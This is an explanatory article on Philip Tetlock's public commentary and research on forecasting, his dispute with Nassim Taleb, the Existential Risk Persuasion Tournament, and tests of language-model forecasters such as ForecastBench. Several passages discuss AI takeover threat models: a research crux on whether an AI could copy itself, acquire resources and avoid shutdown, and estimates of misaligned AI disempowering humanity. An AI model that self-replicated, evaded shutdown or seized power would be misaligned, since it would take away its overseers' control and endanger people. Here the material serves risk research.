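# Philip Tetlock's social media commentary on AI progress, AI risk and forecasting

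## Who Tetlock is and how he argues in public

Philip E. Tetlock is a psychologist and political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He is known for measuring how well experts predict political events, and for the idea of the superforecaster, a person whose forecasts were among the most accurate in his tournaments. Most of those forecasts were on questions that resolved within about a year. Much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence, including studies he co-wrote on the danger AI may pose to humanity and on how well language models (the systems behind chatbots) forecast events. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts on the pace of AI progress. He comments in public through interviews, essays and his X account, @PTetlock.

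In his comments on AI, Tetlock continues a debate he has been part of since the 1980s about whose predictions deserve belief and how to find out.

### From expert judgment to superforecasters

Tetlock's work on forecasting began with the Cold War. He recalled in *How to Win at Forecasting*, a 2012 interview for the website Edge, that nobody foresaw where Mikhail Gorbachev would take the Soviet Union, yet afterwards nearly everyone had a compelling explanation for it. Tetlock wanted predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. He collected about 29,000 of them from 284 experts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The main finding was that experts could hardly beat chance on questions more than about a year ahead. They were also overconfident, and were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time when they claimed to be 80 or 90 percent sure.

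*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that the study behind the book measured typical performance, not the best that people can do, because it had no public winners and losers and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. This is a more careful reading than the common claim that the book proves experts know nothing.

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It trained its forecasters, put many of them into teams and combined their answers by formula. Each year it also moved its top 2 percent into elite groups of twelve. If those people had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the next year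 (regression toward the mean). That did not happen in either of the two years that *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* covers. It is less clear how much of the result was due to individual talent, because the same people also got gifted teammates and the flattering label "superforecaster". Tetlock and colleagues left open how well they would have done without the label. Tetlock described the project for a general audience in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner. The company Good Judgment, which grew out of the project, is separate from FRI.

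The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) came next. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for Tetlock's planning work in October 2021 and later recommended grants of about $6.3 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute*). In its founding announcement, FRI said it would work on problems the earlier tournaments had avoided, such as low-probability events and outcomes too distant to observe. It had just finished the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. It has since added ForecastBench, a running test of language models, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. In one early finding on how fast the models are improving, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, an error score of 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025,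 a score of 0.101, where lower is better.

### How a forecast gets a score

Those error scores are Brier scores, which FRI adjusts for question difficulty. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

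Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90 percent raises that to 0.25. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 100 percent.

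A good score on one question means little, since a reckless forecaster can get lucky. In the analysis of tournaments in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), luck dominates early, and its share of the average score shrinks as questions accumulate. This can happen slowly. If the true probability is 70 percent on every question, a forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected lead of only 0.01 per question over one who says 80 percent. It takes about 340 independent questions before that lead is twice the size of its typical random error. IARPA's tournament had more than 400 questions.

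Skilled forecasting often starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. If one in twenty governments of some type falls in a given year, 5 percent is a sensible starting estimate, and a forecaster who departs from it has to show that doing so improves the score. Events with no precedent have no base rate to start from.

All of this requires known outcomes. Tetlock wants questions to pass the "Clairvoyance Test", which means that a person who could see the future could answer them without asking what the words mean. "Will Greece formally leave the eurozone by May 2013?" passes, and by June 2013 anyone could score it. A question about human extinction by 2100 can be just as precise, but nobody can score it for decades. There are also very few questions like it, so even knowing the answer would do little to separate skill from luck. FRI's announcement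 mentioned one possible substitute, reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That gives people a reason to think hard, but it cannot show that the group is right.

### The @PTetlock account

Tetlock uses his X account to explain scoring, recommend other people's work, mock vague predictions and quarrel. Outside X, the posts are preserved mainly in a printout on the website of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, his fiercest critic. It shows posts from December 2015 to June 2020 found by searching the account for words such as "Taleb", "tail", "GMOs" and "Brier". Very little is preserved from later years. The recommendation site upcarta's *Philip E. Tetlock* page reproduces two posts from early 2022, one praising a thread on Russia's debt and the other a thread on adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design studies together.

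This record is an opponent's selection of Tetlock's arguments about probability and extreme risk up to mid-2020. It doesn't show how often he posted about AI or what he posted about it later, so evidence of his views from 2022 onward has to come mainly from interviews and work he signed.

Tetlock's *Vita* lists five papers from 2023 to 2025 with AI or language models in the title, all co-authored. FRI has its own newsletter and posts as @Research_FRI. Its announcements are the institute's words, even when they describe research Tetlock worked on.

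AI comes up in passing in the printout. On 10 February 2018 Tetlock predicted that the first death caused by a self-driving car would slow public acceptance of the technology, and that more cyclists would die as a result, because people tolerate errors by human drivers. Two days later he asked Taleb, who wants strong precautions against genetically modified crops, whether such crops were more of a threat than "strong AI that can seamlessly navigate through messy human interactions". He was using AI as a debating example and gave no probability. A post of 10 April 2020 is closer to his later work. He asked whose estimates of extreme risks should guide society's spending on contingency plans, and the options included superforecasters, subject-matter experts, a mix of the two, and "Nassim's mood swings". Two years later, superforecasters and experts worked on that kind of question in the XPT.

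### The dispute with Nassim Taleb

Taleb is a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with enormous consequences. He praised *Expert Political Judgment* in that book, and he and Tetlock later wrote a paper together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). In the abstract, they contrast yes-or-no bets with real exposures, whose gains and losses can be of any size, and warn that using the bets to hedge the exposures can be disastrous.

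Taleb built his case against tournaments on that contrast. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because the fall, though unlikely, could be huge. Nobody could tell whether this trader makes money from a record of correct yes-or-no calls.

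A forecasting tournament can score predictions of the probability that a war kills more than a million people. A government planning for war also needs the expected number of deaths in wars above that threshold. Multiplying the probability by a million gives nearly the right answer for thin-tailed quantities, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, once the threshold is high. For fat-tailed quantities, the true figure is larger by a factor of α/(α − 1), where α measures how quickly larger events become rarer. That factor is 2 when α is 2, 7.7 when α is 1.15 (a value Taleb uses in an illustration), and infinite when α is 1 or below. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the chance of more than a million deaths and earn identical Brier scores, but differ almost fourfold on the expected toll if one assumes α is 2 and the other assumes 1.15.

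Taleb (2020) applied this to the Covid-19 pandemic, putting α for pandemics below 1 and referring to the "superforecasters" masquerade. A death toll can't exceed the world's population, so the expected toll is finite, but past averages are still a very poor guide to such quantities.

In May 2020, a few weeks before Taleb published those remarks, Tetlock had used X to defend forecast scoring against Taleb's earlier criticism. On 19 May he wrote that many proper scoring rules exist and that "Nassim should simply propose alternatives to Brier & test his claims." The same day he endorsed a paper on the pros and cons of different rules. He praised proper rules because they give people a reason to report what they believe, and noted that rules differ in how heavily they penalize error. The difference is large for rare events. If something happens to which one forecaster gave a chance of 1 in 100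 and another 1 in 10,000, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but under the logarithmic rule the second forecaster's penalty is double the first's.

Taleb objects to the yes-or-no question itself, so a harsher rule for scoring the same question doesn't answer his objection. By the end of the month Tetlock was demanding, in capitals, to see data on the returns of Taleb's investment strategy, which would not have settled the mathematical dispute either.

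Tetlock has also expressed regret about how he argues. In January 2018 he compared Nassim Taleb's books to fine French food with dog dirt sprinkled on it, then posted the same day that he had wanted "payback" and regretted it. Two days later he wrote that "Ignoring Nassim on tailrisk is foolish" but rejected Taleb's argument that tail risk justifies banning genetically modified crops. In April 2019 he blocked Taleb, while promising to respond if Taleb published a serious critique in a good journal.

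Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo released their critique, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, in 2020, and it later appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Tetlock replied in the same journal in 2022, as he had promised. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers argued that estimating probabilities and preparing for systemic shocks are compatible. They borrowed a framework from research on perception, in which missing fewer threats means accepting more false alarms. By their rough figures, to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters must accept false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31 percent. Better forecasting eases this tradeoff, but how many false alarms to tolerate is a value judgment for policymakers, and someone with Taleb's temperament can choose to tolerate a great many.

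The reply refutes the charge of "masquerade". IARPA wanted quick feedback for intelligence analysts, so it chose questions whose answers experts considered 10 to 90 percent likely, and nobody on the project pretended to measure the tails. Tetlock and his colleagues also make a good argument against strict precaution. Anyone can invent a catastrophe story about any technology, and Taleb's side admits that some of these stories are frivolous. Separating the frivolous from the serious takes some judgment of probability, stated or not. Taleb's side would worry only about processes that multiply and spread as epidemics do. That leaves fewer stories to consider, but somebody still has to judge how plausible it is that a given crop or machine would spread that way.

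In their reply, Tetlock and his co-authors concede more on the central issue than they answer. The trade-off curves come from questions about events with probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, and they accept that this way of measuring accuracy becomes unstable and eventually meaningless as events get rarer. They expect the benefit of their training methods to fall toward zero for such events and say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. For wars with millions of dead, they recommend asking for a whole distribution of outcomes instead of a single probability, which is much of what Taleb wanted. They don't show how skill at answering yes-or-no questions carries over to estimating the size of a disaster.

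*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) attacked that gap. It also asked for proof that better probabilities help anyone, such as what a general would do differently if an estimate of conflict in the South China Sea moved from 15 to 17 percent. Tetlock's side had offered only a thought experiment with a much bigger change, in which a president hears in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has gone from 1 to 10 percent. Taleb's side was also right that one fund's returns prove nothing general, but it then made the same mistake in reverse by asking why superforecasters are not rich. The two sides also disagree about what their joint paper found. Tetlock and his co-authors say it recognised that the approaches complement each other, while Taleb says it found the opposite. Tetlock's own posts from January 2016 weaken his side's account, since he described the paper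 there as "no synthesis; just two position papers rolled into one".

Later evidence partly supports Taleb on forecasts of quantities. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert point forecasts look very fat-tailed, so averaging many experts' forecasts may not produce a reliable number. The finding does not apply directly to the averages that won the IARPA tournament, because those were averages of probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1.

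Taleb's objection applies in full when forecasters estimate the chance of an AI disaster that could kill anywhere from thousands to billions. But extinction does not vary in size, and in Taleb's own formulas the shortcut is exact when every outcome past the threshold does the same harm. The difficulty with extinction forecasts is one that Tetlock and his co-authors admitted in 2022: nobody had tested whether people picked for their accuracy on ordinary questions keep any advantage on extremely unlikely ones.

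## Whether to believe experts or superforecasters about AI risk

In 2022, the median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The claims in Tetlock's own papers are weaker than the one a contributor to an online forum made when the results came out in July 2023. The contributor opened the thread *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* by arguing that Tetlock had shown that superforecasters predict better than experts, so everyone should revise their views on AI risk.

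### What Tetlock has written about the gap

In March 2022, three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing usable forecasts of existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Feedback on the accuracy of such forecasts comes slowly, and good short-term signs of the long-term outcome are hard to find.

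*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) compared two views of forecasting. "Radical Skepticism" holds that small disturbances compound until long-range forecasting is hopeless, while "Moderate Meliorism" holds that some skill survives. On some types of question, experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation from base rates, though they were much less accurate than over the first two years. This gives Moderate Meliorism some support. But the forecasters were experts and the subject was slow change, so the study provides little evidence about superforecasters or a sudden AI catastrophe.

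The XPT report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), recorded large disagreements and very little convergence. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, offered an explanation. It said such stubbornness would be puzzling in people who sift evidence impartially, but less so in people who look for support for what they already believe, once the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome is remote. It added that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were.

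That is the closest these papers come to taking a side, and the evidence for it is ambiguous. Someone who expects danger only from far more capable systems would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts covered nuclear weapons, disease and climate as well as AI. They included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

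Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw the forecasts and arguments of another team. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future, and they gave prizes for written arguments that persuaded others.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
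| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The first two rows show the views of AI experts, and the last two show the views of experts in all fields. The follow-up report that Tetlock co-signed puts the AI experts' extinction figure at 3 percent, though some online discussions put it at 3.9 percent.

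The Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the results that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. One reason is that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so neither group could point to an approaching event that the other had ruled out.

The format didn't help either. In comments below the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting details in the meantime, and described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, another participant, wrote afterwards that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had forgotten that smart people still saw the recent advances as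 mostly hype.

### A second attempt with fewer people

In April and May 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues tried again with 22 people, in an adversarial collaboration meant to find evidence that would change each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

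The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and in about 35 one-hour video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

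The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers should change people's forecasts and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

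Arithmetic partly explains this disappointing result. A forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely each answer is. If a worried forecaster at 25 percent sees a 20 percent chance of a "yes" that would lower their forecast to 6.2 percent, a "no" must raise it to 29.7 percent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. For a skeptic at 0.1 percent, the same rule limits the chance of ever rising above 1 percent to one in ten, so they cannot expect any question, however well chosen, to change their forecast much.

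The project was better at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields (the skeptics put the chance at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88). They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause at least one terrible outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

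So the dispute is largely about speed, but the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, which would not require extinction, the groups' medians were still 1 percent and 32 percent.

### The case for each group

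The superforecasters have a record of scored forecasts, which most experts lack, and they tend to start from base rates. The world usually changes slowly, and no technology has yet caused human extinction. The skeptics in the follow-up also stressed that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that people live in remote and scattered places. They distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning that nobody had checked against real cases.

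Superforecasters' record against experts is less impressive than its reputation. As a commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out, the usually cited comparison used Good Judgment's formula to combine the superforecasters' answers, but a thinly traded prediction market to combine the experts'. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

The experts' best argument is that base rates give no clear answer, because the rate depends on which past events count as similar. Among new technologies, the rate of human extinction is zero. The concerned participants instead compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and pointed out that humans have driven large mammals to extinction on most continents. They also applied the skeptics' argument about long chains of events to survival, which they thought requires many things to go right. People who work with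 AI are better placed to say how such systems behave and how hard they are to control.

That knowledge matters only if the disagreement is about the technology, and a separate exercise suggests that much of it isn't. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), he compared his estimates with those of a group of superforecasters. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about the first three steps. They gave an 80 percent chance that the relevant systems would arrive in time (he gave 65), 90 percent that there would be strong incentives to build them (he gave 80), and 58 percent that they would be difficult to make safe (he gave 40).

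The later steps lowered the total. The superforecasters put the chance of high-impact failures at 25 percent (he put it at 65), the chance that those failures would disempower humanity at only 5 percent (he put it at 40), and the chance that disempowerment would amount to an existential catastrophe at 40 percent (he put it at 95). Multiplying the estimates for all the steps gives about 0.2 percent for the superforecasters and about 5 percent for him.

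Experts and superforecasters differ most on whether governments would contain a dangerous system. This is partly a question about politics and war, on which superforecasters deserve more weight. But the answer also depends on how capable the system is, so the experts' knowledge still matters.

### The first accuracy results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both far outperformed educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple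 rule that extended the current trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, and their median dates for the first gold were 2035 and 2030, respectively. Both groups also forecast how well language models would score on three tests, MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). Across all four forecasts, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

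The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. But they were far from independent, since rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

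The experts may also have done better on AI because they generally expect fast change, a tendency that hurt their forecasts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but the experts did so by more.

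These results remove the main reason for deferring to superforecasters on the pace of AI, but not for deferring to them on extinction risk. In a survey during the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from about 0.2 to 1 percent when they assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. So by their own estimates, faster progress is a reason for more worry, but not enough to bring them up to the experts' 3 percent. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

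Waiting for the extinction question to resolve won't settle the matter. If humanity goes extinct by 2100, the Brier scores will be 0.99 for the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 percent and 0.94 for the experts' 3 percent, but no one will be left to compare them. If humanity survives, the scores will be 0.0038², or about 0.00001, and 0.03², or 0.0009, which are both nearly perfect. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' figure as under the experts', so it would be very weak evidence for the lower figure. Even if 3 percent were the true probability, it would take about 680 independent questions like this one before the experts' expected lead was twice its typical random error.

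### Objections to the numbers

Critics have questioned who took part. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. That difference could easily have raised the experts' median estimate of AI risk. The report acknowledged that the people who signed up were not a representative sample of experts in their fields.

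The superforecasters may not be representative of good forecasters either. According to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25 percent chance in September 2022 that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but the figure is still far above the XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk. Personality might also explain some of the difference. In its summary of the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute observed that skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience, but nobody had measured either trait.

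Others doubted the quality of the debate. McCluskey noticed no one in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Tetlock and his co-authors designed the 2023 follow-up partly to test these complaints. More time, better-briefed opponents and moderated calls still produced almost no change in the forecasts, which Rosenberg and colleagues count as moderate evidence against the complaints. That seems fair, though they had picked both groups for strong disagreement. The study therefore shows that such people can understand each other without changing their views, but not what experts or superforecasters in general think.

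It is harder to tell whether estimates this low are meaningful. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When the question used odds and different examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity below the announcement, thought tournament participants would be less affected by how a question is posed, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. The employee agreed that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied" and said a project on it was under way.

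The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a credible probability needs either a set of similar past events or a well-tested theory, such as the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike. They said that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have neither and so rest on personal judgment, and that nobody can check a forecaster's skill at judging events this rare. They wanted governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

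Tetlock had conceded much of the point about measurement in 2022, in the paper with Karger and Atanasov and in his reply to Taleb. His best answer on policy is the one he gave Taleb, that choosing precautions already requires judging probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still deny that any decision should depend on the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent.

Some of the superforecasters' camp would agree with them on that question. One skeptic in the follow-up said a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. When the XPT's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

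## Whether language models can forecast as well as people

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on yes-or-no questions about the next few months. Nobody had yet compared them with superforecasters on the same questions at the same time. Tetlock has co-authored papers with different results. In one from 2024, a group of language models was about as accurate as a human crowd. In another, which introduced ForecastBench, superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

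### Twelve models against a human crowd

For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The model's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50 percent to every question. Groups of people usually forecast better than their individual members, so the two researchers worked with Tetlock and Indre Tuminauskaite to test whether groups of models do too.

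*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open-source models, on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions covered topics ranging from the war in Gaza to Indian air quality. The researchers asked each model every question three times, with a prompt telling it to act as a superforecaster. They took the median of these answers, up to 36 per question, as the group's forecast and compared it with the median forecast of the tournament's human participants, 925 of whom made at least one prediction.

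The model crowd's average Brier score was 0.20 and the human crowd's was 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and the model crowd beat that by a statistically significant margin.

That is weak evidence of equality, because it rests on only 31 questions. Judging by the spread of scores in the paper, the difference is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the data fit a human lead of 0.09 about as well as a model lead of 0.07. With scores this scattered, it would take about 500 questions to detect a gap of 0.02, which is roughly what separated superforecasters from the best model in late 2025. Fewer would be enough if both crowds tend to do badly on the same questions.

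The models also leaned toward "yes". Their average forecast was 57 percent, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 percent) happened. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the pooled forecast, though picking the best of twelve models after the fact makes it look more accurate than it is.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether the two crowds were close enough to count as equal, allowing a difference of up to 0.081, which they admitted was wide. In September 2024, FutureSearch pointed out in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that, by this standard, a forecaster who always says 50 percent would equal the human crowd. Superforecasters, at 0.146, would also equal the general participants on Good Judgment's public site, at 0.195, which would contradict the finding Tetlock is best known for. FutureSearch's arithmetic is right, though the company sells AI forecasting and disclosed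 that simple chatbots as good as the papers claimed would make much of its work obsolete.

In a larger study from the same period, Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley gave a model access to news searches. The model scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Scott Alexander noted that Halawi's team had 3,672 questions to Tetlock's 31, and saw no reason to think the two results really differed. A small human lead that was statistically significant in Halawi's study would be undetectable in a study the size of Tetlock's.

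To get thousands of questions, researchers usually backtest, asking a model about events that have already happened but that it supposedly doesn't know about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how answers leak into such tests. A model asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100 can infer that the answer is no if it knows the question has already resolved, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Models can also find and copy the human forecasts they are supposed to compete with. Tetlock's study avoided the first two problems by asking about the future, which is also why it was so small.

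### Tetlock's own claims

In December 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Tetlock on Testing Grand Theories with AI* quoted Tetlock's proposal to use language models on an old problem of his, testing grand theories of politics. These theories are hard to test because their predictions always depend on other things staying equal. He suggested having models reconstruct rival schools of thought as they stood around 1990, along with the forecasts each would have made.

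The models would first have to pass an "ideological Turing test" by imitating a school of thought well enough that its members accept the imitation as fair. John Mearsheimer, a leading "neorealist", would judge whether a model could produce arguments he had never made but would endorse. Neorealists explain world politics by competition between states for power. A model might be asked how far they would revise their views of Russian expansion if someone less ruthless than Putin had succeeded Yeltsin. Next, the models would have to reproduce each school's current forecasts for 2025 to 2050 and the reasoning behind them. Finally, they would combine the best of all the schools and try to beat each of them on new questions. Tetlock described that last stage as a test of whether models were approaching superhuman intelligence.

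The 1990 part of the plan has the same weakness as backtesting. Text from the 2020s describes how the Cold War's aftermath turned out, so a model trained on it may give a school more foresight than its members had. Tetlock warned about hindsight bias and relied on new questions to correct for it, but forecasts for 2050 will take decades to score. The plan also depends on conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if something else does. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), FRI tested models on such forecasts about a year earlier and found that the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

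Tetlock was much bolder a few weeks later in *Can AI Predict the Future?* (2025), an article about the twelve-model study in Knowledge@Wharton, which his university's business school publishes. He called the result a "paradigm shift" and said that "AI predictions aren't just matching human expertise" but changing how people think about forecasting. He added that the aim was not to replace humans and that the best forecasts combine human intuition with machine precision.

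The study supports the remark about combining forecasts more strongly than the one about expertise. When the researchers showed GPT-4 the human crowd's median, its score improved from 0.17 to 0.14. Averaging its original forecast with the human median scored better, at 0.13. But the human forecasters were whoever had signed up on Metaculus, and 31 questions were too few to show that the models matched even them.

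*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock also co-wrote, held models to a higher standard by comparing 17 of them with superforecasters on 200 questions. It used human forecasts collected in July 2024, half a year before the Wharton article. The superforecasters beat the best model by a margin that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The models did only about as well as the median member of the public, even with news searches and, on some questions, access to a human crowd's forecast. The paper also noted that Tetlock's earlier twelve-model study had too few questions for much statistical power.

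### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due, so no answer can be in a model's training data. A new round starts every two weeks, and the scores change nightly as events resolve. Half of each round's 500 questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from databases. One example is whether riots in the Philippines will rise above their recent average. FRI calls the two kinds "market questions" and "dataset questions" and weights them equally.

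Forecasters who join in different months answer different questions, so comparing their raw Brier scores would be unfair. FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by how far off the market was. On dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that attributes each score partly to the forecaster and partly to the question. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on questions where an older model scores 0.16, and a new system later scores 0.06 on an entirely different set of questions where the older model scores 0.12. Both beat the older model by 0.06, so FRI rates them equally.

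The method assumes that the older model was equally good both times. If its knowledge had become outdated in between, the later questions would look harder than they were, and the new system would look better than it is.

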